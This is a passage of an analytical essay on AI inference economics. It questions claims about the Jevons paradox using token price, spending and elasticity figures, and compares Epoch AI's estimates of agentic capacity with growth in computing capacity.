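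Some appeals to the paradox get the price change backwards. In June Fortune (2026) quoted the economist Torsten Slok calling the doubling of Silicon Data's index "Jevons paradox in action", but that index tracks the average price per token, not spending. In May 2026 customers of Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many models, used 20% more tokens and spent 43% more, according to Vercel (2026). The average price per token therefore rose 19% that month, so cheaper tokens cannot explain the rise in spending.

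By November the opposite claim had become popular. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, said the paradox had stopped holding over the previous two months. World Journal's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026) reported that token use on OpenRouter had grown 44-fold since the start of 2026 and spending 7.6-fold. It also reported that OpenRouter's measure of elasticity had fallen from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 so far in the fourth. Even at 1.2, spending would still rise as prices fell.

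Demand also grows for reasons other than price, so we can't conclude from flat spending that price cuts have stopped attracting new use, or from the huge growth of early 2026 that price cuts caused it. For example, Ramp's October figures fit an elasticity of 1.07 if demand had no other source of growth, but they fit Lisk's 0.78 equally well if demand would have grown 7% that month at constant prices. The same problem makes learning rates hard to estimate when production and time rise together.

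Jevons was also writing about how much coal people used, not how much they spent on it. The closest equivalents to coal for AI are computing power and electricity. A provider that accepts a lower profit margin can sell more tokens for the same revenue and use much more computing power and electricity.

### Capacity for running agents

Token volume can't grow faster than computing capacity unless each token takes less computation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

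The computing figure comes from Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips of each type the main vendors have sold. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that these estimates draw on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Epoch AI counts each chip at its peak speed in 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic. To estimate agentic capacity, it combines the sales data with its Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

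Memory matters because an agent's saved context grows with every step. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations can fill a chip's fast memory and force the operator to move some of the saved data to slower storage. A new chip with more memory and faster connections can therefore run many more agents even if its arithmetic speed improves much less. Agentic capacity per unit of computing capacity rose 77% (4.6 divided by 2.6). Some of that increase probably came from buyers moving to a new generation of chips, so it may not recur every year.

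Agentic capacity is a better guide to possible usage than raw computing power, but token volume can grow at a different rate. Google's token total grew about sevenfold in the year to May 2026. If its capacity grew 4.6-fold, it must have processed about 50% more tokens per unit of capacity, perhaps by using smaller models, caching more text or leaving fewer chips idle. Assuming a fixed number of tokens per chip would be the same mistake as assuming a fixed amount of electricity per computation, which earlier forecasters did.

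Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI forecast that a shortage of computing power was probably near if current trends continued, especially for agents with long contexts. It expected the most capable AI to get more expensive for people willing to pay, while everyday users moved to smaller models. Chip rents did rise, and businesses moved some work to cheaper models. But in September, according to UA.News, Anthropic significantly cut the prices of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI halved the API price of GPT-6 Sol. The price forecast has been wrong so far, although "near" is too vague to score it properly.
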